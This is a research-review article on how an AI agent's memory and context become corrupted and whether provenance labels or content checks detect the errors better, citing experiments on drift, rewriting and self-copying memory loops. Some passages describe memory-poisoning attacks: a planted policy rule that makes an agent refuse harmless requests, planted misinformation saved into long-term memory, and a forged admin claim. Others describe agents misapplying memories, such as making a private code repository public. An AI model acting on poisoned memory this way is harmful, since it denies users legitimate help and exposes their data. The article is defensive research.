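# Detecting corrupted context in AI agents by where content came from

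## What an agent's context is and how it can be judged

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a company database. The model keeps nothing between steps, so the software around it has to supply again, as text, everything the model should take into account in its next step. This text is the agent's context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) included when sampling from the model. In practice, the context consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, the results that tools returned, and notes the agent wrote earlier, perhaps weeks before.

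Some of those notes are wrong. An attacker may have planted them, a case security researchers have written a great deal about. But errors can also arise without an attack, when an agent miscopies a number, summarizes something imprecisely, or keeps relying on a fact that has since changed.

There are two broad ways to look for such errors. A content check compares a note with known facts or with other notes. A provenance check records where each piece of text came from and trusts some origins less than others, regardless of content. Provenance tracking comes from computer security, where it is used to keep hostile input away from sensitive operations. Whether it also detects errors better than content checks when there is no adversary, and under what conditions, is a separate and harder question.

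### The loop

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe an agent's work formally. At step $t$ the agent has a goal and a belief state $b_t$, its working picture of a world that it cannot observe directly. From these it forms a plan and turns the plan into an action $a_t$, usually a tool call, after which the world is in a new state $s_{t+1}$. Then the agent takes in the result and updates its memory:

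$$o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Here $o$ is the observation and $m$ is the memory, the notes that the agent stores outside the model. An updated belief state then starts the next round. In these equations, an old mistake can carry forward through both $m_t$, from which the agent makes its new memory, and $b_t$, which affects how the agent reads the next observation.

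An agent that handles a company's invoices might read a request, open an invoice with a tool, and write a note of the total. A week later, someone asks for a budget report. The runtime, the ordinary software that stores notes and runs tools, finds the note and places it in the context, which no longer contains the invoice.

The agent works from notes because space in its context is limited. A developers' guide from Anthropic describes "context rot", the finding that a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the context grows. The guide covers three remedies: compaction, in which the model summarises what has happened so far; clearing old tool results; and memory. All three save space, but they can also remove the original text from the model's context, so the model no longer sees the text that would reveal a mistake in a summary.

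Notes also differ in how closely they follow their sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, points out that agents often transform information when they write it to memory, by summarising documents, merging observations or inferring preferences from behaviour. A note made in any of these ways is a derived note, as opposed to a copied one.

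### What makes a note corrupted

The clearest case is a false note. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li et al., 2026) uses the term "memory hallucination" for an agent storing made-up content as truth. It distinguishes this from obsolescence, where the stored information was correct but is now out of date, such as a user's old address.

A note can also claim more than its source supports. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a memory that a user "moved to Boston because of the new job". The history supports this only if it shows the move, the job, and that the job caused the move. If the user mentioned the move and the job in separate conversations and never connected them, the agent has invented the link, and the note is unsupported even if it happens to be true.

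This is common even without an attacker. Liu and Zhao audited 400 unedited notes from two collections of long conversations, checking them first against the passages each note cited and then against a wider search of the earlier history. Between 17% and 21% of the notes were still unsupported after the wider search. Nearly 60% of the notes that had looked unsupported on their citations alone had support elsewhere in the history, which the agent had failed to cite. Two models labelled the notes, with blinded adjudication where they disagreed, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

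The last kind is the hardest to see, because the note may be accurate but used where it isn't relevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's personal leanings, such as impatience or care about cost, and then gave them professional tasks to which those leanings were irrelevant. The memories shifted the settings that agents passed to their tools in all eight models. The rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios as a stress test, so these figures do not estimate how often the problem occurs in daily use.

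Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives another example. The model spent many hours in the original version of a Pokémon game looking for TEA, an item that a guard demands in a later remake but that does not exist in the original.

### Three questions about one note

These kinds of corruption involve three questions that apply to any note: is it true, does its source support it, and where did it come from?

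Work on language models already separates truth from support. Lin and colleagues distinguish factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the user's input. Wang and colleagues also distinguish support from origin. In their scheme, one text derives from another if it was produced by transforming the other (copying, extracting, summarising or translating it). One text supports another if a reader who sees only the two texts, and takes the first as given, would find the second sufficiently warranted by a threshold fixed beforehand. Because derivation depends on how a text was produced rather than on what it says, an inaccurate summary still derives from its source even though the source doesn't support it.

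Suppose the invoice total is €4,718 and the agent copies one digit wrongly. Later, it condenses its notes for the month.

| Text | True? | Supported? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice: "Total €4,718" | Yes | It is the source | Outside document |
| Note: "Invoice total €4,118" | No | No | Model's copy of the invoice |
| Summary: "The order came in under €4,500" | No | By the note, yes; by the invoice, no | Model, from the note |
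| Summary: "The order cost more than €4,000" | Yes | By both | Model, from the note |

If the company requires a manager's signature on payments above €4,500, the agent now pays without asking for one. A support check that compares the summary only with the note it was based on misses the error, while one that goes back to the invoice finds it. Judging the miscopied note by its origin also misses the error if the note is labelled "invoice", because the invoice itself is reliable. A rule that distrusts everything the model derived would flag both the false summary and the true one.

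The answers can also differ in other ways. If the supplier had misprinted the total and the real price was €4,118, the agent's mistake would have produced a true note that its source contradicts. Copying the total correctly would have produced a false note that the source fully supports.

### Recording origin without knowing the truth

When the agent opens the invoice, the runtime can log which tool ran, which file came back and when, without checking the supplier's arithmetic. Wang and colleagues point out that, for agents in general, the runtime can directly log which texts went into a step and which text came out, but nobody can directly observe whether the inputs support the output. A person or a model has to judge that, or the agent simply asserts it, for instance by citing a source, and such an assertion is the weakest of these kinds of evidence.

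*Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves a proposition about its own memory design. If every stored item cites a recorded fact, and every fact points to an observation still in the archive, then the system can recover the exact set of recorded sources for any item, and ordinary additions and revisions preserve this property. The proposition holds "independently of extraction accuracy or the truth of generated summaries", so a store can have a complete record of origins and still be full of errors.

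The runtime's log of where content came from is coarse, though. If ten documents were in the context when the model wrote a note, the log lists all ten, and identifying which of them the note came from requires comparing contents or relying on the model's account. Many systems record even less. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, observe that most agent memories are flat text, in which what the agent saw and what it inferred look alike. Their design stores verbatim passages separately from factual claims and requires every claim to point to at least one passage. A pointer shows only that the passage exists, so whether it supports the claim is still a matter of judgement.

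So origin is not the same as truth, and it helps a detector only to the extent that notes of different origin are wrong at different rates. It is reasonable to expect that they are. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat a first-hand observation differently from a claim reported by an untrusted agent, much as people do. But the error rates have to differ in the case at hand. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a store that an agent fills with its own answers, and found that marking the records with their provenance changed the outcome only when the mark correlated with truth.

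### Drift and poisoning

Corruption of an agent's context is called drift when it arises in ordinary use and poisoning when an attacker plants it. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the autonomous agent OpenClaw, describes both. In its poisoning example, an attacker inserts a made-up policy rule into memory, and the agent keeps refusing harmless requests in later sessions. In its account of drift, the agent strays from its task as imperfect representations of the context accumulate, without anyone manipulating it. Lam and colleagues divide the field the same way, into intrinsic drift and extrinsic threats.

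However, papers use these names inconsistently. Lam and colleagues use "memory drift" for stored knowledge that gradually departs from the truth, as when repeated summarising turns a taste for mildly spicy food into a love of very spicy food. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for an "adversarial or misleading memory" that diverts an agent. It tests its detector on attack benchmarks, and one of the four components of its drift score is whether neutralising a memory removes the attack. Conversely, *Gemini 2.5* uses "context poisoning" for goals and summaries that had filled up with misinformation about the Pokémon game, although no attacker was involved.

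The distinction between attacks and drift matters here because knowing where content came from helps more against attacks. OWASP, a software-security organisation, lists "Memory & Context Poisoning" among its top ten risks for agents. Its post *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) identifies the core problem as untrusted input that an agent carries forward. Such input typically arrives through a channel that outsiders can write to, such as a web page or an incoming message, so labelling the channel already narrows the search. In drift, the source is often sound and the damage happens when the agent copies or condenses it. The content to check is then the agent's own derived notes, which include much of what makes memory useful. A good result for origin labels against attacks is therefore weak evidence that they would detect drift.

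### What "better" would mean

A detector flags some notes as corrupted. Its recall is the share of corrupted notes it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged notes that are corrupted. A correct note it flags is a false positive.

Liu and Zhao's data illustrate this, if we treat "supported" as "correct". Of their 400 notes, 391 received a settled label, 313 as supported and 78 as unsupported. A verifier model decided which notes to admit to memory, so a rejection counts as a flag. One verifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, saw only each note's own citations and admitted 90.4% of the supported notes and 84.6% of the unsupported ones. It therefore rejected 12 unsupported notes and 30 supported ones, for a recall of 15% and a precision of 29%. Flagging notes at random would have given a precision of 20%. When the same model was given more of the history and told to check each relation in a note, it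 rejected 18 unsupported notes and 29 supported ones. Catching more errors with about the same number of false positives is the clearest way for one detector to outperform another, but with only 78 unsupported notes, the gain was within the range of chance ($p = 0.24$).

Precision also depends on how rare the errors are. With recall $r$, a false-positive rate $f$ among correct notes, and a share $\pi$ of corrupted notes,

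$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If 2% of notes were bad instead of 20%, and the citations-only verifier still flagged the same shares of good and bad notes, about 3 out of 100 flags would be correct. A comparison between judging notes by origin and judging them by content therefore has to use the same notes, or at least sets with a similar share of bad notes.

Checking labels also takes less time and computation than checking content. The runtime fills in a note's label when it stores the note, while a content check typically needs another call to a model or a return to the source. Lam and colleagues expect checks on every memory update to slow an agent noticeably, perhaps too much for real-time use. A label-based detector may be the sensible choice even if it catches somewhat less, particularly if it only decides which notes get a content check.

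A detector can also harm useful work, and how much depends on what happens to a note once it is flagged. Asking the user to confirm a figure takes only a moment, but deleting the note can make the task fail. In Liu and Zhao's tests, missing memories damaged later answers, as distorted ones did. A content check that rejects whatever conflicts with established memory would reject a user's new address because it conflicts with the old one. Origin checks can be even less selective. A rule that discarded every derived note would catch every error in every summary, but after three weeks of work it would leave the agent with only raw transcripts.

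## How context goes wrong when nobody attacks it

In experiments, researchers have reproduced at least six routes by which errors enter an agent's context during ordinary use. A detector's options depend on what the route leaves in memory. Some routes leave a false statement, which a content check could catch in principle. Others leave an acceptable statement from a source that is wrong for the task. In two cases, the agent makes a mistake even though the source is reliable and the statement was true when the user made it.

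### Copying a past mistake

Many agents store each finished task together with the steps they took, and retrieve similar tasks later as worked examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies types of attack in network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks. The researchers varied what the agent could add to its memory along the way, and measured the percentage of tasks it got right:

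| What the agent may add to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every run | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Runs that match the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing every run made the first two agents worse than storing nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, whether or not that output was correct. If the agent copies an error, it saves that copy as an example for later tasks. To test whether errors were responsible, the researchers replaced the recorded path with the correct one in the examples the driving agent retrieved. The agent performed better from the start, and under the two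 looser policies the improvement grew as the runs went on.

The first row of the table is in effect an origin rule, since it keeps out everything the agent produced itself. That rule beat having no filter for two agents and made no real difference for the third. A strict content check beat the origin rule by 22 points on hospital records and 10 on driving, because it kept the agent's successful runs. But it used the known answers, which an agent at work doesn't have. A language model judge is the more realistic content check, and it did 14 points better than the origin rule on hospital records but 3.5 points worse on driving. When the same kind of judge also decided which old records to delete for poor results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

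An agent can also keep the lessons it infers from its runs, such as rules or skills. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a wrong lesson can return after it is deleted, because the record of the run preserves the actions it led to, and the agent may infer the same lesson from that record. They tested four memory designs over ten rounds, with three models and three text-based benchmarks (household chores, online shopping and simple science experiments). Agents that kept only records solved 53.5% of new tasks on average, and agents that kept only lessons solved 49.0%. The best design solved 59.9%. It kept the records, drew up lessons for a task if they seemed useful, and discarded those lessons afterwards.

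In that last design, storing the lessons instead of discarding them lowered success in all four settings the researchers tried. Success on household chores fell from 54.7% to 26.7% with the model Llama-4-Scout, and from 96.0% to 92.7% with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

A smaller experiment compared correct lessons with incorrect ones. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop with incorrect lessons amounts to a single task, so this is better evidence that correct lessons help than that incorrect ones hurt. The evidence that wrong lessons lead to more wrong lessons is also weak. A lesson was considered suspect if the agent did worse on tasks where it had retrieved that lesson. In most of six settings, lessons with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points, but the tasks where they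 were retrieved may simply have been harder.

Records and lessons both come from the model, so labeling both "model" doesn't distinguish them. A label that marks derived notes does, and in these tests it would have been somewhat informative. Checking the content of the lessons was less reliable. On the shopping benchmark, having GPT-5.5 vet each lesson before storage raised the success rate of the lessons-only design from 38.7% to 46.0%. But permanently adding the vetted lessons to the design that normally discards lessons lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

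### Rewriting a note until its meaning changes

Memory software often rewrites what it stores, and each rewrite can make a statement sound more certain. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversation into short "facts". In the test sessions, someone mentions early on that Alice is an admin, the conversation moves to other topics, and Alice later loses that role. When the session included this change, both products updated their notes, and an agent that controlled access made no wrong decisions on 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, both products kept a confident statement that Alice had become an admin, with nothing to mark it as old. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other.

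Those percentages depend mostly on how many of the requests needed more than Alice's real access rights, so they don't estimate a general error rate. Kwon's comparison of different phrasings of the same false claim is more useful. All five models wrongly granted 81% of requests when told flatly that "Alice's clearance is admin", compared with between 0% and 40% when told she was "probably an admin". Attributing the flat claim to a user, or to an official system that had never made it, mostly made no difference. A summary that drops the word "probably" therefore removes the cue these models respond to. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding from another experiment, in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

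Repeated rewriting can also distort a note. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 problems from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. The model solved all 19 without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those problems, revising its notes after each one. After ten rounds it solved only 52.6% of them. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved all 19. Both conditions used the same correct solutions, so the damage came from the rewriting.

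The effect held up over ten repetitions on a larger set of 33 problems. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% of them per attempt, and solved every problem at least once in ten attempts. After ten rounds of rewriting, it solved 38.5% per attempt and never solved 13 of the 33. The researchers found that the model grouped unrelated problems together and dropped the conditions under which its lessons applied.

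Newer models show the pattern too, though less sharply. Zhang and colleagues let four of them inspect, revise and delete their own memory over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and then fell to 68%. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost all their gains. Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain, rising from 40% without memory to a peak of 58% and ending at 48%.

Errors do not build up like this in every system. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) put a memory through 20 rounds of consolidation, about ten times the usual number, and the share of made-up content in its derived notes went from 26.6% at the start to 24.7%. Rare facts and answer quality did decline, by 12% to 13%.

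The difference probably depends partly on whether the original material survives. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries if each summary replaces its source. Each round loses something, and a mistake already in memory also affects which notes the agent retrieves for the next summary. If the agent can go back to the originals, the error should stay roughly flat. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this prediction. Agents that could keep raw solutions alongside their lessons were about twice as accurate as agents that had to rewrite everything.

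A single distorted note can greatly increase failures on tasks that depend on it. When Liu and Zhao replaced a correct note with a distorted one and left the rest of the context unchanged, failures rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models. Removing the correct note raised failures by 93 to nearly 100 points on questions that needed it. They also found that successive rewrites increasingly changed the stated time of an event and whether it was described as planned or as having already happened.

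### Using an outdated fact with the new one in view

Facts change during a long task, and an agent may keep using the old version even though its context contains the new one. A user might work out a catering bill for 40 guests and mention two weeks later that only 30 are coming. The bill in the agent's notes is now wrong, though the user never said the bill had changed.

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 234 scenarios to measure how well memory systems track changing information, separately from ordinary forgetting. They first wrote each scenario as a list of updates, so that a program could replay it and compute the right answer. The program also computes the answer a careless reader would give, such as an old total that needed recalculating. A language model then turned the list into a conversation spread over many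 sessions.

With the whole conversation in context, Qwen-3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each answered 14.9% of the 322 questions correctly. They gave the answer a careless reader would give on about 65% of the questions. GPT-5.4-Nano scored highest among the models that read the full conversation, at 27.7%. The conversations were short by current standards, at roughly 3,000 to 15,000 tokens, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. But all three models are small, and the scenarios were designed to mislead.

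An older benchmark, LongMemEval, gives a better estimate of how common the problem is. Fan and colleagues put all the evidence for each question into the prompt, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash still got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Model judges from two families agreed that 16 of those failures came from using a stale or incomplete version of the facts. That is about 5% of all questions, and probably an overestimate, because human annotators blamed this cause less often than the model judges did.

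A source label doesn't help here, because the same user supplied the catering bill and the new guest count, and both were accurate at the time. Comparing notes with each other isn't much better, since a bill and a guest count don't visibly conflict until someone does the sum. Fan and colleagues built a memory that tracks which facts replace or depend on others. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 14.9% to 36.3%, with the largest single gain coming from marking replaced facts. They treat the gain as an upper bound because the design targets the same mistakes as the benchmark. Such marks are part of a note's provenance in the broad sense, but they record time and dependence rather than source. They also require a model to read the content and decide that one fact replaces another.

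### Applying a preference where it does not belong

Dabas and colleagues found that true memories led all eight models to shift their tool settings. In one scenario, the agent remembers that its user skims novels, then sets a tool's validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive" before merging a large product catalogue.

To show that the memory caused such a choice, the researchers ran each of their 105 scenarios five times under each of three conditions: with no memories, with neutral ones, and with memories of a particular leaning. A fixed set of rules counted the share of critical settings that moved to a worse value compared with the run without memories. If that share is $r_n$ with neutral memories and $r_b$ with the leaning, the drift is

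$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Across the eight models, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.33 to 0.78. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, as when a memory about "economy" travel nudges the agent towards a setting that happens to have the same name. To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues paired tasks with memories written for other tasks. With these pairings, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

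Real tools have settings of the same kind. A scan of 6,062 public tools marked 10% as vulnerable. The researchers then searched for memories that would push GPT-5.2 towards a worse setting in 50 of the marked tools and 50 of the others. They succeeded with 42 of the marked tools and 3 of the others. In one case the agent made a private code project public, exposing code covered by American health-privacy law.

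The memory about novels would pass every test described so far. It is true, the conversation supports it, and it came from the user, the source an agent has most reason to trust. Its scope is limited, though, because the user was talking about leisure reading. Three widely used memory frameworks often worsened the problem by storing the preference as a general instruction without that context. A support check could catch such a note, because the user never said anything so general. But the drift also appeared when the researchers gave the model the full memories, including their context, and a support check would have found nothing wrong with those.

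### Carrying one user's rule into another's work

When several people share an agent, a rule that suits one of them can produce wrong results for another. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a count of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores the explanation. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number with no sign of the error.

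The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this sort by hand, each sensible for the user who introduced it. They then gave an agent running on GPT-4o related tasks from other users, all of which it had solved correctly without the convention. With the convention in shared memory, the agent's results were wrong in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases, and in 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace. The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors and tasks they might affect, so these figures measure how readily the agent reuses such rules, not how often colleagues' rules clash in practice.

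In most failures, the agent gave a wrong answer without any visible error. On one hospital database, 98% of failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. The other database has a more complicated structure, so the borrowed rule broke the agent's code more often, and 41% of failures produced no answer.

Yang and colleagues also tried a content-based remedy, in which a model rewrites each interaction before storage to remove anything specific to one user. In the Slack workspace, this cut contamination from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases, contamination fell less, from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the memory there included program code. The rewriting removed the request for rounded costs but left the rounding command in the stored code, which the agent then copied.

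Here a note's origin can reveal a problem that its text does not. "Last year means the past 12 months" is neither true nor false in general, and the only warning sign is that somebody else said it. Yang and colleagues suggest labelling stored material with the user, task and scope it belongs to, but showing the model such a label is not always enough. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) labelled every shared preference with its user's name and told the models to give priority to the current user's own preferences. The models still sometimes applied other people's preferences, such as one for business-class flights. Ignoring everything from other users would defeat the purpose of sharing a memory, which is to learn from colleagues.

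### Storing what the agent read in the background

Some personal agents check email, news or messages at regular intervals without a request from the user. OpenClaw calls this the heartbeat. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) noticed that the heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's own conversation, and that the chat window hides it by default. Whatever the agent reads in the background therefore becomes part of the context for the user's next question. Before the software compresses a long session, it may also use a model to select which parts to save permanently.

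The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to follow this path from reading to behaviour. They posted misleading claims there about software security, finance and academic references. The claims misled the agent in up to 61% of cases within the same session, and apparent agreement among other users had the largest influence. Routine saving moved claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and claims affected behaviour in a new session at rates of up to 76%. Some claims still got through when the researchers mixed them with ordinary posts and left OpenClaw's context pruning on. The tests used a version of OpenClaw from January 2026, and a partial fix was proposed the following month.

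This is a borderline case of drift because the researchers planted the false claims. But the posts contained only misinformation, with no hidden commands, and an email from a well-meaning colleague who recommends the wrong software version could affect the agent in the same way. The paper describes the loss of the source as laundering. When a user asks the agent to search for something, the answer usually comes with a reference that the user can inspect. After background reading, the agent may present the same claim as its own knowledge, without the origin that would have been a useful warning.

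### Drift and poisoning compared

In their survey, Lin and colleagues sort attacks on memory by the access each requires, such as writing to the agent's data collection, asking the agent ordinary questions, or controlling a web page it will visit. *Hidden in Memory* describes one such attack, in which a document causes an assistant to store a made-up fact about its user that affects only later conversations. In all of these attacks, the content is already harmful when it arrives.

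Lam and colleagues place poisoning at the stage where an agent takes in information and drift at the stage where it consolidates its notes. That fits repeated summarising, but the experiments above show drift at other stages too. Background reading introduces errors at intake. Outdated facts and misplaced preferences cause errors when the agent uses them, though the stored note may be accurate.

Planted and honest errors both spread when an agent retrieves, summarises and reuses what is in its context. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes an experiment in which an agent learned skills over several rounds. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, but also removing everything derived from them recovered more. Wang and colleagues propose that honest mistakes carry over into derived material in the same way. An attacker can plan ahead, and one attack in the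 survey uses memories designed to survive rewriting and to match the questions a user is likely to ask. Honest errors aren't designed to spread, but an agent can produce new ones on every run.

An attacker wants the agent to take a particular action, so researchers can test for an attack by counting how often the agent takes it. Drift has no target, and it appears as a gradual fall in success or as a plausible wrong answer. Yang and colleagues and Dabas and colleagues could both identify it only by running the same task with and without the suspect memory, which rarely happens when an agent is in daily use. Chen and colleagues add that a defence designed around an adversary puts no limit on contamination that arises without one.

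At least one study tests the same memory software with both honest errors and an attack. Kwon gave mem0 and LangMem honest remarks that had gone out of date and a planted sentence claiming that Alice was now an admin. Both products turned both kinds of input into similarly confident statements, and the agent acted on them in the same way. If the attacker is an outsider, an origin label could separate the planted sentence from a colleague's outdated remark, but it would mark the remark as trustworthy even though it is also false. Kwon did not run a detector on the two sets of notes, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of check would catch more of either.

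### What each route leaves behind

In the table below, "false text" means that a content check or a support check could find an error if it had a fact or an original to compare the text with. "Telling origin" means that the source, if the runtime recorded it, gives a reason to doubt the text that the text itself does not.

| Route | What is in memory | Where it came from | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
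| Copying a past run | Wrong steps or a wrong answer | The agent, like the correct runs | False text |
| Reusing a wrong lesson | A rule that is mistaken or too general | The agent, as a derived note | False text, with a weak hint from origin |
| Repeated rewriting | A claim stronger than its source, or distorted | The agent, as a derived note | False text, with a weak hint from origin |
| Using an outdated fact | Old and new versions, each accurate at the time | Often the same user | Neither; dates and dependencies help |
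| Misplaced preference | A true statement about the user | The user | Neither; scope helps |
| Another user's rule | A rule that is valid for someone else | A different user | Telling origin |
| Background reading | A claim that may or may not be true | An outside source, often unrecorded | Telling origin if it survives, and sometimes false text |

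## What happens to a memory that an agent fills with its own answers

The agents that Xiong and colleagues studied copied their own stored mistakes and then stored the copies. But their tasks varied, so the results don't show what happens when such a loop runs for a long time. Chen and colleagues built a much simpler loop to find out. It has no attacker, and after the start, the agent itself mistakenly writes every false record, based on what it has read. The researchers also tested a content check and an origin label on this loop, so their results are direct evidence for choosing between the two.

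### The experiment

All the records in the memory concern one fact about an invented company, such as Palgrove Dynamics' third-quarter revenue of 28.35 million. The false version differs by one digit, at 28.36 million. A model can't know the answer from its training because the company doesn't exist.

The memory starts with ten records, and in the main conditions either one or nine of them give the false number. At each step, the software picks eight records at random and shows them to the agent with a plain question about the revenue. It then adds the agent's answer to the memory as a new record and never deletes any, so after 150 steps the memory holds 160 records. The prompt contains no warning that some records might be wrong.

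The experiments used five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Most conditions covered three invented companies per model, and the central condition covered 44.

### Copying and the direction of drift

What happens to the memory depends on how readily the agent repeats a falsehood it reads. Chen and colleagues describe this with a copy function, $\gamma(\varphi)$, the probability that the agent answers falsely when a share $\varphi$ of the retrieved records is false. They measured it by counting answers. The table shows part of the result for the 44 companies, in runs that started with nine false records out of ten. The middle columns show how often the agent answered falsely, by how many of the eight records it saw were false.

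| Model | 1 false | 4 false | 6 false | 7 false | 8 false | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | too few cases | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The copy function determines whether the false share tends to rise or fall. Suppose the memory holds $n$ records and a share $f$ of them is false. Let $\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)$ be the chance that the next answer is false, averaged over all the sets of eight records the agent might see. The new answer adds one record, which is false with that probability, so the expected change in the false share is

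$$\frac{nf + \gamma_{\text{eff}}(f)}{n+1} - f = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eff}}(f) - f}{n+1}$$

The share of false records therefore tends to rise when the next answer is more likely to be false than a record picked at random. Each new answer changes this share less as the memory grows, because the denominator gets larger.

A simple threshold follows for a memory that is almost clean. If the agent sees $k$ records and very few are false, the chance that one of them is false is about $kf$. The agent then repeats it with probability $\gamma(1/k)$. The falsehood spreads if $kf\,\gamma(1/k) > f$, which means

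$$\gamma(1/k) > \frac{1}{k}$$

With eight records, the limit is 12.5%. An agent that repeats a lone false record more often than that will tend to multiply it.

The same reasoning applies to a memory that is almost entirely false. The truth spreads in such a memory if the agent picks out a lone true record more than 12.5% of the time. According to the table, Gemma did so in 7% of cases, Phi-4 in 9%, Qwen in 10%, and Granite and Ministral in 14%. So three of the five models would tend to leave the memory as it is, and the other two are just above the threshold.

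Mathematicians model such processes with urns. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes the original version, Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls settles over time, but the level it settles at is random.

In a more general urn, the chance of adding a red ball is some function $G$ of the current proportion of red balls. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) restates a theorem that, if $G$ is smooth, the proportion settles at a point $p$ where $G(p) = p$ and the slope of $G$ is at most 1. If there are several such points, the proportion has a positive probability of ending at each, according to *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008). The agent's memory is approximately an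 urn of this kind, with $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ as $G$, and the 12.5% threshold is the slope condition at zero. If both ends are stable, the same starting memory can become almost clean or almost entirely false.

It can never become completely false, however. The software deletes nothing, so any true record present at the start is still there at the end. If the memory starts with $T_0$ true records and has grown to $n$, then

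$$f \le \frac{n - T_0}{n}$$

With one true record at the start and 150 false answers, the limit is 159/160, or 99.4%.

### Two outcomes from the same start

The results fall into two groups. Of 220 runs that started with nine false records out of ten, 39 ended with at most about 31% false records, 173 ended with at least 51%, and 8 ended in between. The average false share at the end was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it, so an average over such runs is a poor guide to what will happen to any one memory.

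Two of Gemma's runs had very different outcomes, although in both the agent first saw seven false records and one true one. In one, it answered correctly and went on to give 148 correct answers out of 150. In the other, it gave the false number and repeated it 146 times. The two runs concerned different invented companies.

In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps correctly predicted the outcome. Waiting until step 30 gave no better prediction. Chen and colleagues could not derive this result from their equation, which suggested that four of the five models should recover from this start. The equation treats the eight records as independent draws, but in a memory of ten records they are far from independent.

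The table suggests part of the explanation. At the start, a draw of eight of the ten records includes the only true one 80% of the time, so Gemma's chance of a false answer is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 94%. One correct answer raises the number of true records to two out of eleven. The agent then sees both about half the time, and its chance of a false answer falls to 51%, well below the 82% share of records that are false. A single correct answer can therefore shift the memory toward mostly true records. For Qwen, the same correct answer lowers the chance only to about 90%, still above the share of false records, and all of Qwen's runs ended with mostly false records.

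Differences between companies also affected the results. Half of the 20 Gemma runs that started with only one false record out of ten ended with mostly false records. That doesn't fit the table, in which Gemma repeated a lone false record 3% of the time. In another set of runs covering nine companies, all five models ended with mostly false records for the same four companies and mostly clean records for the other five. The models may have shared a preference between the two numbers for a given company. This wouldn't show in the table, because runs heading for a false memory rarely produce a mixed set of records, so the middle columns mostly describe companies for which the model favoured the true number.

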